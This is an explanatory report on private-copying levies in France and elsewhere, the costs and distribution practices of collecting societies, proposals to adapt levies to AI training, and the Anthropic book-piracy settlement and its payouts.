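Private copying means copying for personal, non-commercial use, such as moving songs from a CD to a phone. EU law lets member states allow this without the rightsholder's permission as long as rightsholders receive "fair compensation". Most member states raise the money through a levy. In France, a new phone goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer or importer pays a fixed sum per phone to Copie France, which collects for every group of rightsholders. For phones above 64 gigabytes the sum is €14 before tax, according to Copie France's *Barèmes de rémunération pour copie privée applicables au 1er janvier 2026* (2026).
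2. The seller includes the charge in the price. Most buyers have never heard of it.
3. Copie France passes the money on every month to the societies that represent authors, performers, producers and publishers.
4. These societies spend a quarter of it on cultural projects and distribute the rest.

A commission sets the rates. Rightsholders have half the seats, device makers and consumer groups have a quarter each, and an independent chair presides. If the members can't agree, the government can't set the rates for them, as the chair explained in Commission copie privée's *Compte rendu de la séance du 11 décembre 2025* (2025). The commission relies on surveys that ask people how many songs, films, pictures and books they have copied and where they got them. Copies from pirate sites don't count. The answers affect the size of the levy and how it is divided between music, film, pictures and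 text.

### The same copying at different prices

France collects about €250 million a year from its copying levy, or roughly €3.60 per resident, and about three-quarters of it comes from phones. Few other countries charge as much. The table compares France with Finland, which pays rightsholders from the state budget, and with three countries where CISAC estimated what a working levy on phones, computers and tablets could raise.

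| Country | Basis of the figures | Charge on a new phone | Money per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Levy in force | €14 above 64 GB | About €3.60 |
| Finland | State payment, 2024 | None | About €1 |
| Japan | CISAC's estimate | €4.28 | €1.78 |
| Poland | CISAC's estimate | €3.33 | €1.13 |
| Nigeria | CISAC's estimate | €1.15 | €0.05 |

Income and phone sales explain why Nigeria would raise so little, but not why levies differ between neighbours in western Europe. In April 2026 French rightsholders proposed a €30 levy on new laptops. A manufacturers' representative pointed out that Germany charges €10 and Belgium and Italy charge nothing, according to the commission's *Compte rendu de la séance du 15 avril 2026* (2026). A French buyer of a €250 refurbished phone pays €10.08 in levy, including tax. French rightsholders think the second owner should pay because that person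 makes new copies. The German charge is €1, because Germany treats the first payment as enough and exempts phones that dealers buy and resell within the country.

### Putting a price on a copy nobody sells

The French calculation starts with the amount rightsholders receive when someone buys a work new. The commission multiplies that amount by 15%, its long-standing estimate of what a copy is worth compared with an original, and then by the number of lawful copies the average owner makes on a device.

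Suppose a song costs 60 cents and half of that goes to rightsholders. Each copy is then worth 4.5 cents (30 cents × 15%). If the average owner copies 100 songs onto a phone, the music part of the levy should be €4.50. The commission repeats the calculation for the other kinds of work, adds up the results and divides by the phone's average storage to get a rate per gigabyte.

The first number in the formula has become very hard to choose because people now mostly stream music. In early 2026 rightsholders used the price of buying works to calculate a levy of €22.90 for the average new phone, including €11.94 for music. Manufacturers wanted to include streaming, which brings in less than a cent per play. According to the commission's *Compte rendu de la séance du 13 mars 2026* (2026), this cut the value of a copied song by a factor of 143 and that of a film by a factor of 157. With the manufacturers'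 values and no other changes, the levy on the same phone would be about €4.70, mostly for books, where the two sides nearly agree.

Rightsholders argued that streaming is a kind of rental, so its price is a poor guide to the value of a copy that people keep. One of their representatives compared using that price to pricing a holiday home by averaging sales with rents. Manufacturers replied that someone who wants to hear a song chooses between buying and renting. Both arguments have some force, but the manufacturers' result is odd because it would make a single book worth 534 songs.

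The rightsholders supported their figures with a survey of 1,000 people, which suggested that the average person would pay €1.69 to copy a song. The survey is weak evidence. According to the commission's *Compte rendu de la séance du 12 février 2026* (2026), 39% of respondents valued the copy at nothing, so the average depended heavily on the highest answers, even after the pollsters capped them at €5. Owners of refurbished devices said they would pay €2.06, more than it costs to download the song.

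Pierre-Jean Benghozi, an economist who assists the commission, tried several other ways of valuing music copies, and all of them gave values far below the current method's. He also found that people make 38% fewer copies per phone than in 2017, according to the commission's *Compte rendu de la séance du 26 mars 2026* (2026). Rightsholders disputed his approach and noted that his figures left out the income of authors and performers.

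Because such a wide range of answers is defensible, the make-up of the commission matters a great deal. In AFNUM's *Rémunération pour Copie Privée* (2023), the manufacturers' members complained that rightsholders could block any improvement to how the commission works. France's highest administrative court has annulled the rates for refurbished devices once (Creative Industries News, *France's highest administrative court annuls the agreement on private copying rates*). After government inspectors criticised its statistics, the commission spent most of three years rebuilding its surveys. The main rates for phones have not changed since 2018.

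Disputes like these also delay payments in other countries. CISAC found that levy income peaked in 2016 because of legal settlements and that, after adjusting for inflation, income in 2023–2024 was about the same as in 2007–2010.

### Work phones and floppy disks

Buyers pay the levy whether or not they copy anything, so a firm that buys 50 phones for its staff pays €700 in French levies. To get the money back, it has to sign a declaration that the phones are for work and show that it has told its employees so. Officials reported that some businesses can't claim because sellers never sent them the right invoices. Copie France says refund claims take up a large part of its staff's time.

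In January 2026, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for businesses to avoid the levy. It ruled in a German case that being a business doesn't by itself exempt a buyer, because self-employed people may use one phone for everything and employees may copy music onto work phones. But companies must be able to get an exemption or a refund if they can prove that the devices are clearly for purposes other than private copying. A written certificate from the buyer can be enough if a national body can check it.

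Refunding the levy to professional buyers would work poorly for computers, because 40–50% of those sold in France are for professional use. Copie France and manufacturers are therefore negotiating a system that would exempt some professional sales from the start.

At the beginning of 2026, France still had no levy on laptops or desktops, though its official list included cassettes, minidiscs and floppy disks, the last at one and a half cents each. But France has kept up with new devices better than most countries. Its levy income grew by 82% after inflation between 2000 and 2023, according to Ministère de la Culture's *Droits d'auteur et droits voisins* (2024), partly because the commission can add phones and tablets without a new law. Canada's levy covers only blank audio media, and a 2004 court ruling is an obstacle to extending it to devices with built-in storage. Japan's list also hasn't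 kept up, and CISAC reported sharply declining revenue there.

Changes in technology can also remove copies from the levy. Dutch collecting societies wanted HP and Dell to pay for songs and films that subscribers download inside a streaming app. In April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that these downloads aren't private copies, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Streaming Without Copying* (2026). The streaming service makes and encrypts the file, and the subscriber can't move it and may lose it after cancelling. The rightsholder keeps control and has already licensed the use, so there is no harm to compensate. The same reasoning may threaten levies on television recorders that lock recordings to a subscription. France charges up to €30 for some recorders and set-top boxes.

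Cloud storage has had the opposite effect. The Court of Justice has ruled that copies in the cloud can be private copies, though countries need not charge cloud companies directly. French rightsholders calculate that cloud copies account for €8.50 of the proposed €22.90 levy, almost all of the increase from the current €14. Manufacturers object that French law doesn't clearly cover cloud copies and that automatic backups inflate the count.

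### Spain's state money

Spain abolished its levy on copying devices at the end of 2011 and compensated rightsholders from the state budget instead. Audiovisual producers' societies challenged the scheme, and in June 2016 the Court of Justice ruled against it. The judges accepted that a state may fund the compensation, but only if the people who make private copies ultimately bear the cost. Spain's budget also drew on taxes paid by companies, which can't benefit from an exception for private individuals. Spain brought back a levy in 2017.

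At the French commission's April meeting, a rightsholders' representative said the Spanish scheme lost at the Court of Justice because its payments were unrelated to the harm. The Court didn't decide that point, because it had already settled the case on the question of who paid.

A second weakness of state funding is that governments can cut it. Finland's government halved the compensation to €5.5 million in 2024, according to CISAC. A levy is somewhat better protected, because its income depends on device sales and doesn't compete with other public spending in the annual budget. But governments can cut levy income too. A 2024 decree in Paraguay halved the income from levies on imported devices, and a second decree restored it in 2025.

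### Money without names, and a share for culture

The levy's main strength is that it can raise money with very little information. A musician can receive a share even if no record shows that anyone copied her album. The societies still have to decide how to divide the money, using evidence such as surveys, sales or broadcasts, so each payment is only an estimate of what the person is owed.

Because the claims are so imprecise, spending part of the money collectively is easier to justify. More than 20 countries set aside some of it for cultural or social purposes, including festivals, artists' pensions and training. France sets aside a quarter, which is about €60 million a year at current collections. A representative of visual artists told the commission that this money helps keep the country's cultural life going.

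Amazon objected to a similar arrangement in Austria, where half of the levy went to social and cultural institutions. It argued that it shouldn't have to pay unless all the money went to the people entitled to compensation. In 2013 the Court of Justice allowed such arrangements, provided that they actually benefit those people and don't discriminate. While arguing about rates in March 2026, French manufacturers also insisted that only rightsholders should benefit from the levy.

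The objection applies most strongly to foreign rightsholders. If French people copy an American singer's album, she suffers whatever harm the levy is meant to compensate, but a grant to a theatre festival in Lyon is unlikely to help her. A French songwriter who receives less in royalties might at least benefit from the fund.

### Borrowing the levy for AI

The Polish legal scholar Madera proposes the device levy as a model for AI in *A statutory compensation model for AI training based on the copy levies* (2025). Developers would pay a fee in proportion to the protected material they used, and authorised organisations would distribute the money. Madera thinks a levy would be simpler to run than ordinary licensing and would help creators who can't afford to negotiate. The legal scholars Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia have proposed a related statutory licence, under which the works would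 be identified after training and the payments due to their owners calculated.

Device levies are a good comparison for collecting payments for AI training data. In both cases, a few companies can pay for copying that involves an enormous number of rightsholders, and owners don't need to find and sue each user.

Distribution is harder. Madera acknowledges that a levy can't show precisely whose works a developer used, so some people may receive too much and others too little. Madera suggests compulsory disclosure of training data, a central registry of works, and possibly payments based on each work's contribution to the model. These changes would make the system more accurate, but it would lose much of the simplicity that made the levy attractive. Benghozi told the French commission that methods for measuring a work's contribution to an AI model are complex, costly and hard to repeat regularly.

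Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) takes the other side of this trade-off, arguing that a levy on revenue would remove the need for itemised reporting. Open Future's later plan for a charge on selling model access builds on that idea, as does Mistral's call for a content levy. This approach is closer to how device levies work, but individual payments would be approximate.

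An AI company also has less excuse than a phone maker for not knowing what was copied. EU judges allow countries to charge manufacturers because it is hard in practice to identify who makes private copies and what they use their devices for. An AI developer does the copying itself, often from datasets it has assembled, and could at least keep a list of sources. The list wouldn't show who owns each work, but it would be better evidence of what was copied than a survey asking 1,000 people what they remember copying.

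The price of a levy on AI training would be even harder to justify than in France. A copied song at least has a shop price to start from, but there is no retail price for training a model on a novel. The harm many authors fear is competition from the model's output, which a count of copies doesn't measure. Direct deals between publishers and developers offer some evidence of a price, but mainly for large catalogues.

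Charging a percentage of revenue would avoid the need to value each copy. The draft that led to the European Parliament's resolution suggested an interim fee of 5–7% of AI companies' worldwide revenue. Open Future complained that the draft didn't explain whose revenue or which activities would count. The percentage also wasn't based on any measurement of harm, so a government that adopted such a rate would have to defend it as a political choice.

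The reasoning in the Dutch streaming case supports leaving works out of an AI levy if rightsholders keep them under technical control and license them themselves, as Open Future's plan would for anything behind a paywall. The case concerned a different copyright exception, so it doesn't decide anything about training. A levy suits openly published works better, especially those by photographers and writers who are too small to get their own deals.

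## How much do these systems cost to run, and who gets the rest?

A levy is cheap to collect, but the money passes through at least one collecting society, and often two or three, before it reaches a writer or musician. Established societies in western Europe keep about a tenth of the money on average. Publishers, cultural funds and foreign societies take shares of the rest, and individual creators receive very unequal amounts of what is left.

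### A 10% average with two meanings

The 10% figure comes from *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, needed a typical running cost for a model of how to license AI training. Peukert started with a list of 163 EU societies, compiled from national registers and the membership lists of umbrella bodies, and looked for each society's latest accounts or transparency report. This produced usable figures for 19 societies (the study names only 18), whose average overhead in 2024 was 10.1%.

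Societies use "cost" to mean either the commission they hold back from payments or what they spend on staff, offices and computers. Peukert recorded the two separately but combined them in the average. Peukert used a society's own published cost ratio if there was one, then the commission, and if neither was available, divided spending by collections.

A society's running costs and the commission it charges can differ widely. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) pays British writers for photocopying and other secondary uses of their work. In the year to March 2025, its costs came to 12.7% of its income, according to its *Annual Transparency Report* (2025). It charged members a commission of 10%, then decided to refund part of it, which brought the rate down to 6%. ALCS's *Directors’ Report, Strategic Report and Financial Statements* (2025) shows that investments account for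 most of the difference. They earned £1.95 million, about a third of the society's running costs. Some of that income was earned on royalties the society hadn't yet paid out, so writers bear part of the cost without seeing a deduction.

An average for single societies also leaves out the fees that add up when money passes through several. British schools and businesses pay the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) for photocopying. The agency passes the money to separate societies for authors, publishers and visual artists, which pay the rightsholders, according to its *Annual Transparency Report 2025* (2025).

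1. The CLA deducts 11.6%, leaving £88.40.
2. ALCS deducts its 10% commission, leaving £79.56.
3. ALCS sends the money to Australia's Copyright Agency, which takes 14.9% for administration and 1.5% for a cultural fund, according to an information sheet from the Copyright Agency (2026). The novelist receives about £66.50.

None of these fees is unusual, but together they take a third of the money.

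A new scheme would probably cost more than 10%, at least at first. The societies in Peukert's sample mostly handle music and text, and many have been running for decades. They already have members, agreed tariffs and databases of works. Peukert acknowledges that the sample contains hardly any societies for film, visual art, record producers or press publishers. He also acknowledges that coverage is mostly below 15% outside the five best-represented countries.

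Established societies can also buy good data cheaply. Data on books cost ALCS only £3,815 because publishers already catalogue books in a standard way. It paid more than £100,000 for data on films and broadcasts. Nobody sells a similar catalogue of blog posts or amateur photographs.

### Why small pools cost more

Large societies don't all have low overheads. PRS for Music, which licenses songs in Britain, spent 8.1% of its income on costs in 2025, and its *Annual Transparency Report* puts its payments that year at more than £1 billion. The German music society GEMA collected slightly more, €1.34 billion, but spent 14.1% of it, according to its *At a Glance*. GEMA also publishes a lower ratio of 13.1%. Spain's SGAE charged an administration fee of 16.57% on a much smaller income, according to CISAC's *SGAE distributed 360 million euros among over 97,000 members in 2025*.

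| Society | Money handled | Overhead | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS for Music, UK | Over £1 billion paid out in 2025 | 8.1% | Costs as a share of income |
| ALCS, UK | £45.2 million collected in 2024–25 | 12.7% | Costs as a share of income |
| GEMA, Germany | €1.34 billion collected in 2025 | 14.1% | Costs as a share of income |
| Copyright Agency, Australia | About A$460,000 received from ALCS | 14.9% | Deduction for administration |
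| SGAE, Spain | €393 million collected in 2025 | 16.57% | Administration fee |

Comparing a society's payments with its collections in the same year gives a misleading estimate of its overhead. SGAE paid out €360 million, which suggests an overhead of 8%, about half its actual fee, so part of that money must have come from earlier years. In the United States, ASCAP paid out $1.76 billion in 2025 and took in about $1.95 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP paid out a record $1.76bn to songwriters and publishers in 2025*. That gap of between 9% and 10% may also differ from its actual overhead.

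The MLC (2026) reports that it has distributed more than $3.5 billion since 2021. Streaming services say they have paid about $250 million for its costs, including setup, which is roughly 7 cents for each dollar distributed. SoundExchange, which pays performers for internet radio, may by law deduct its reasonable costs before paying anyone. Because streaming services cover its costs, a scheme like the MLC can advertise that it takes nothing from creators while costing about as much as one that charges them.

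Fixed costs matter most when the pool is small. A society needs a database, accountants, lawyers and a complaints desk whether it distributes £10 million or £1 billion. In an invented example, a new fund spends £5 million a year on these things, plus 3% of what it collects.

| Money collected | Running costs | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £5.3 million | 53% |
| £100 million | £8 million | 8% |
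| £1 billion | £35 million | 3.5% |

Britain's orphan-works scheme is an extreme case. Its planned running costs for the first four and a half years were about seven times the licence fees it took in.

Running costs also depend on how many people a scheme has to pay. ALCS has 42 staff and paid more than £35 million to over 111,000 writers in March 2025, an average of about £315 each, according to its *Review of the Year 2024-2025* (2025). Its annual costs come to about £50 for each of those writers. A fund that owed each writer £10 a year couldn't afford to work like this. It would have to automate almost everything, hold small sums until they added up, or pay organisations instead of individuals.

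### Authors and publishers

After covering its costs, a society has to divide the rest between creators and publishers. Kopinor gives creators about three-quarters of Norway's Bookshelf money for older books. In Belgium and Germany, disputes over whether publishers were entitled to any share of some payments went to court.

Reprobel, the Belgian society that collects payments for photocopying, wanted Hewlett-Packard to pay €49.20 for each multifunction printer it sold, according to Ó Fathaigh (2016), in *Court of Justice of the European Union*. Belgian law gave publishers half of such payments. In *Hewlett-Packard v Reprobel* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a country can't give publishers part of the compensation owed to authors if the publishers have no obligation to let authors benefit from it. The relevant EU directive didn't list publishers among the rightsholders owed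 compensation. Standeford (2015) reported in *Publishers Not Entitled To Compensation Under Reprography Exception, EU High Court Rules* that the ruling implies schemes of this kind across Europe don't cover publishers.

In Germany, the society VG Wort had long shared its copying-levy income between writers and their publishers. Legislators changed the law in 2008 to protect this arrangement, but an author sued at the end of 2011, and in April 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled largely in the author's favour. Publishers then had to return money they had already received.

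Publishers soon recovered part of this income. The EU's 2019 copyright directive let member states give them a share again, and Germany did so for money that societies received from 7 June 2021. Authors are now entitled to at least two-thirds unless the society decides otherwise, according to *Die Neuregelung der Verlagsbeteiligung*, a presentation by the German publishers' and booksellers' association, the Börsenverein. VG Wort had previously given authors 70% for fiction and journalism but only 50% for scholarly books. Scholarly authors may still receive less than two-thirds, but a 2021 Börsenverein position paper noted that any such split would need a new decision by the society's governing bodies.

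Authors tend to do worse where newspapers and company reports make up much of the copying. Australian businesses pay the Copyright Agency for a licence that lets their staff copy articles and, since a recent extension, use them in AI prompts. The Copyright Agency (2026) sets aside 52% of the money for newspaper and magazine publishers, 40% for books, journals, magazines and websites, 7% for a writers' fund and 1% for an artists' fund. Writers may also receive some of the 40%, but newspaper publishers usually own the copyright in what their staff write, so most of the money for news goes to companies.

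### What the typical writer receives

The best evidence on individual payments comes from ALCS, which gave researchers anonymised data on everyone it paid. In 2017 it paid £30.3 million to 78,743 writers, according to CREATe's *ALCS Authors’ Earnings Report*. The average payment was £385, but the median was £143, so the lower-paid half of writers received at most about 19% of the money.

Payments used to be more unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone receives the same amount, to 1, when one person receives everything. For all the writers ALCS paid, it fell from 0.72 in 2004 to 0.65 in 2017. The median payment rose from £80 to £143 over the same period, faster than prices, while the number of writers paid more than doubled. These figures leave out anyone who received nothing.

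Payments from collecting societies may be more unequal than professional writers' other income from writing. Kretschmer and Hardwick (2007), in *Authors’ Earnings from Copyright and Non-Copyright Sources*, surveyed 25,000 British and German writers. Among British professionals, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was 0.63 for writing income and 0.78 for payments from the collecting society ALCS. In Germany it was 0.52 for writing income and 0.67 for payments from VG Wort. Kretschmer and Hardwick explain that societies pay according to use, while publishers often spread some of the risk by paying an advance before anyone knows whether a book will sell.

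The later ALCS data seem to contradict this, but both results could be right. In CREATe's 2018 survey of writers of all kinds, the coefficient for writing income was 0.80, well above the 0.65 for ALCS payments. But that survey included many part-time writers who earned very little from writing, and its median writing income was only £3,000. Payments from a society may be more evenly spread than writing income across everyone who writes, but less evenly spread among those who write for a living.

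Unequal payments can be fair. If thousands of schools copy one textbook and nobody copies another, paying both authors the same would pay one of them for copying that never happened. But the figures show that a scheme that pays according to use will give most creators a small supplement and a few a substantial sum, so campaigners who present it as a living for ordinary writers are promising too much.

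### Foreign writers, cultural funds and unclaimed money

Societies in different countries collect for each other's members. In 2024–25 ALCS received at least £10.6 million from partner societies abroad and sent £3.8 million of that year's income to societies representing foreign writers. British writers therefore gained from the exchange, perhaps because English-language works are widely copied and broadcast abroad.

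Foreign writers depend on two societies agreeing on who should be paid. The Copyright Agency pays money from ALCS only to people who live in Australia for tax purposes. If the list includes someone who doesn't, the agency divides the fee among the others. The sums are probably small, but a writer who has moved from Melbourne to Toronto could lose payment for work that British schools copied.

Switzerland's ProLitteris collected about 35 million francs for its main distribution in 2025, according to its *Report on the main distribution in 2025*. About 19 million went to its members and about 12 million to other societies and organisations at home and abroad. The remaining 4 million or so presumably covered costs and other deductions. The other societies may pass their share on to creators, but each transfer can add another fee.

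Cultural deductions are usually smaller than France's 25%. In 2024–25 the Copyright Agency's cultural fund gave A$1.96 million to 86 projects, according to the agency's *Letter to Members from Chair* (2025). Each of the six novelists shortlisted for the Miles Franklin award, a major Australian prize, received A$5,000. ALCS has no fixed deduction and donated £192,295, about 0.4% of its income, to organisations that work with writers. These grants may do more for a few writers than the same money would if a society spread it across tens of thousands of accounts, but a committee chooses who benefits.

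At the end of March 2025 ALCS had yet to distribute a larger sum, £16.6 million, which was 37% of what it had collected that year. Most of this was probably a matter of timing, because its payments during the year included £15.1 million from earlier years. Only about £113,000 was money that it had tried and failed to deliver. The society says that finding a writer who is owed a small payment often costs more than the payment itself. It has an online tool that lets writers check for unclaimed fees.

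ALCS invests unclaimed money and uses the returns to keep its commission down, so its members gain a little when other writers fail to claim. American publishers will similarly gain when the MLC shares out unmatched royalties. The conflict of interest is much weaker at ALCS, because members benefit only from the investment returns and the amounts are small.

### When a society spends the money on something else

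Some of the best-documented failures involve spending that a society did openly and considered legitimate. In 2019 an author of specialist and non-fiction books sued VG Wort for deducting money from his payments. Some of the deductions went to book editors and some to a fund that supports academic publishing. In October 2021 a regional court in Munich ruled that VG Wort had no right to make either kind of deduction from his payments between January 2016 and September 2019 (Landgericht München I, 2021).

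The appeal court, OLG München (2023), largely agreed. It limited the ruling to his specialist and non-fiction books and ordered VG Wort to tell him how much it had deducted. In November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance, and an Advocate General gave an opinion in February 2026, more than six years after the author had sued. Few writers would spend that long in court over an annual payment of a few hundred euros, even if they suspected that their collecting society was wrong.

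The earlier dispute over publishers also showed that a vote doesn't protect authors whose interests differ from the voters'. VG Wort's governing bodies, which include both writers and publishers, had approved a division that the courts later found unlawful.

In 2014 the EU adopted a directive intended to make societies more accountable. It gave members the right to vote on deductions, investments and the use of money that a society can't distribute. Societies must keep royalties separate from their own funds, justify their deductions and normally pay out within nine months of the end of the year in which they collected the money. They can treat royalties as money that can't be distributed only after three years and a real search for the owner. They must treat members of foreign societies no worse than their own, and publish a yearly report on their income, costs and undistributed sums.

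These reports let readers compare ALCS's costs, commission and refund, and Britain kept the requirement after leaving the EU. ALCS's auditors carried out a list of prescribed procedures and found no errors, but stated that they were giving no assurance on the report as a whole. Ten years after the directive, Peukert found usable cost figures for only about one society in nine. The others didn't necessarily break the rules, since some may publish reports that are hard to find or that use different definitions. But with so few figures to compare, a writer would struggle to tell whether her own society was expensive.

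The directive also did little to change how authors and publishers divide the money. A society can follow every transparency rule and still send most of the money to publishers, if the law allows this and the society's members have agreed to it.

### Would an AI licence fee reach the author?

In a paper posted on 16 October 2026, Elena Izyumenko, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, criticises the argument that AI companies must pay for training because creators have a human right to be paid. Parliament's March resolution had made a version of that argument. According to Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, Izyumenko objects that licence fees go to rightsholders and not necessarily to the people who made the works. A fee could be justified in creators' name while "leaving creators themselves with little or nothing".

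The argument depends on separating two rights that people often treat as one. A UN treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, protects the material and moral interests that authors have in their own work. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property as property, which a company can own. If a singer has signed over all her rights and an AI developer pays the label £1 million, the developer has respected the label's property right, but the singer may get nothing. Raising the price of training and improving creators' pay are therefore separate goals, and a law can achieve the first without the second. This doesn't show that developers should pay less.

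Direct deals between AI companies and large rightsholders are likely to have the same weakness. A freelance illustrator isn't a party to them, and whether she gets paid depends on a contract she may have signed years before anyone trained an AI model.

Current EU law is meant to help authors mainly through their contracts. They are entitled to appropriate pay from a publisher and can ask for more if a work earns far more than expected. But a writer who makes such a claim is challenging a company she hopes will buy her next book. Geiger, Scalzini and Bossi (2025), in *Time to (Finally) Reinstall the Author in EU Copyright Law*, argue for moving from contractual protection to remuneration rights. Under such a right, the user of a work owes the author directly and usually pays through a collecting society, whatever the terms of the publishing contract. Senftleben and Izyumenko (2025), in *Author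 remuneration in the streaming age*, examine the same problem for services such as Spotify and Netflix.

According to infojustice's summary, Geiger proposes replacing the EU's opt-out with a compulsory payment for commercial AI training, which would go directly to authors. Existing European schemes of this type sometimes give producers half the money, so authors might not receive all of it.

Two features would protect the author's share. The first is a non-waivable claim, which authors can't sign away. Without that, a publisher could add a line to its standard contract transferring the claim to itself. The second is a guaranteed share. If the law reserved half of a £1 million fee for authors and the fee covered 1,000 books, each book would bring its author £500 before costs, or £450 after a 10% overhead. Open Future's plan has both features, and SoundExchange already pays performers a guaranteed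 share.

Neither feature controls what a publisher pays for everything else. A publisher that expects a novelist to receive £450 from an AI fund could offer her an advance of £4,550 instead of £5,000. How often this would happen depends on how much publishers compete for her books. The Norwegian and American schemes show that a society can pay out a reserved share, but not whether publishers or labels later cut other payments to offset it.

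Izyumenko also considered a levy on AI companies that would fund culture in general, and found weaknesses in both that and an individual right to payment. A publisher can't take an author's share of a general levy, because there are no individual shares. But grants from the levy don't pay a novelist for the use of her books, and she has no claim if the committee turns her down. An individual right gives her that claim, but somebody has to find every author and work out what each is owed. For most authors, the sum may be smaller than the £50 or so a year that ALCS spends for each writer it pays.

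## What have the first payments for AI training shown?

The largest payment to authors by an AI company so far is big enough to justify the cost of distributing it. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Each claimed book should bring in about $3,100. Rightsholders claimed 91% of the eligible books, and running costs and legal fees take about 8% of the settlement. These are good results compared with older schemes, but the settlement covers a small part of what Anthropic downloaded and compensates rightsholders for piracy, not training. Payments for training itself have mostly gone to large companies, on terms that are rarely public.

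### What the $1.5 billion is for

Anthropic copied about five million books from Library Genesis and two million from Pirate Library Mirror, two online collections of pirated books. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued. Judge William Alsup's fair-use ruling covered training on legally acquired books but not downloading pirated copies, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide from the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. Alsup then let the three sue on behalf of other rightsholders, but only over the piracy. Anthropic settled before the trial, set for December 2025.

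The expected price of $3,000 a book reflects what a trial might have cost Anthropic. American copyright law lets courts award damages for each infringed work without proof of loss, and the notice to rightsholders gave a range of $200 to $150,000. Alsup compared the $3,000 with the usual minimum of $750. By his reasoning, a company that bought one copy of each book and trained on it would owe nothing more, so $3,000 is a poor starting point for a training fee.

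Rightsholders gave up their claims over Anthropic's copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025, including copying for training. They can still sue over anything it did later and over what its models produce. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), an announcement by one of the authors' law firms, the settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and stated that it had used none of them to train its commercial models. Some objectors asked for additions such as a licensing scheme or credit for sources in Claude's answers, but the court ruled that the settlement could not deliver them.

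### Which books counted

A book qualified if it met four conditions:

1. Anthropic had downloaded it from LibGen in June 2021 or from PiLiMi in July 2022.
2. It had an ISBN, the publishing trade's standard book number, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.
3. Somebody had registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication.
4. The registration came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

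The lawyers searched the seven million files and found 482,460 qualifying works, about one for every 15 files. That ratio overstates the exclusions, because many files were copies of the same book. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live*, a blog post relaying the settlement's explanation, gives a rough breakdown: three million duplicates, 2.5 million works in other languages, most of them without American registration, and 1.5 million works in English. On those figures, about a third of the English works qualified and hardly any of those in other languages did.

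The registration rule reflects copyright law, which allows awards without proof of loss only for books registered in time. Authors outside the settlement can still sue Anthropic, but those without a timely registration would have to prove their losses from the copying, which may be very small for a single book.

Authors often left registration to their publishers. In the Authors Guild's *Survey Results Detail Publishers’ Failure to Register Authors’ Copyrights*, more than 500 writers reported on 864 books whose contracts required the publisher to register the copyright. They said the publisher had failed to do so for 804 of them (93%). Writers with a grievance were much more likely to answer, as the Guild acknowledges, so the true failure rate must be far lower. Some of the books may also not have been among those Anthropic downloaded. The publisher Macmillan has offered to compensate authors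 who lost an award because it failed to register their books.

Other writers couldn't tell why their books were missing from the settlement's list. In Literary Hub's *On Feeling Left Out of the Anthropic Settlement*, an author describes finding a book published in March 2022 in a searchable copy of LibGen but not on the list. That copy dates from 2025, so the book may have reached LibGen after Anthropic downloaded its copy. Only a company's own records can show this, and Anthropic had to hand over its files because it was being sued.

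### Who claimed, and what it cost

The settlement's administrator, JND Legal Administration, wrote to everyone it could identify, using contact details from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers and book-trade databases. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), 506,194 people and companies connected with 99.5% of the listed books were sent a notice that did not come back as undeliverable.

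Many claimants in the Anthropic copyright settlement waited until the last days. Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about bad deals, reported in *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) that claims covered 54% of the books on 19 March 2026, 11 days before the deadline. Hershberger reported in *Nearly All Works Claimed in Anthropic Suit* (2026) that the final count was 119,876 claims for 440,490 books. Class actions typically attract claims from about 10% of those eligible.

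Two things probably explain the difference. JND started with much better records than a museum trying to trace a photographer, because every book had a registration with a name on it. And $3,000 is worth the paperwork, unlike the 10p that Britain's orphan-works scheme would pay for a non-commercial use.

The table sets out where the $1.5 billion goes, leaving aside interest.

| Item | Amount | Share of the fund |
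|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' fees | About $101.5 million | 6.8% |
| Lawyers' expenses | $3.0 million | 0.2% |
| Reserve for later costs, including the administrator | $18.2 million | 1.2% |
| Awards to the three lead plaintiffs | $45,000 | Under 0.01% |
| Left for rightsholders | About $1,377 million | 91.8% |

The lawyers first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, thought even the lower figure would be a windfall. She started from the lawyers' hours and rates, which came to $27.1 million, and awarded nearly four times that. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) puts the award at about $2,953 an hour. Two law firms left out of the award have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

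The settlement's overhead of 8.2% is slightly below the 10% average that Peukert found for European collecting societies. The comparison makes the settlement look more efficient than it is, because its costs are spread over unusually large payments. These costs come to about $279 for each claimed book. The administrator's estimated bill of $15 million accounts for only $34 of that, but even $34 a work would use up most ordinary royalties.

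Every book receives the same amount, however well it sold. The parties therefore avoided the arguments over value that delayed American cable royalties for years. An equal split is easy to accept when the pool contains only books and the wrong was the same in each case.

In the settlement, money for unclaimed books goes to the people who did claim. Rightsholders withdrew 1,802 books, and nobody claimed about 40,000 others. If rightsholders had claimed those too, each book would have brought in about $2,865 instead of $3,127, so the unclaimed books added roughly $260 to every successful claim. Owners who neither claimed nor withdrew get nothing and have lost the right to sue over the piracy. The American streaming licence will share out its unclaimed royalties in a similar way, but only after several years, whereas the settlement's claim period closed about six months after preliminary approval.

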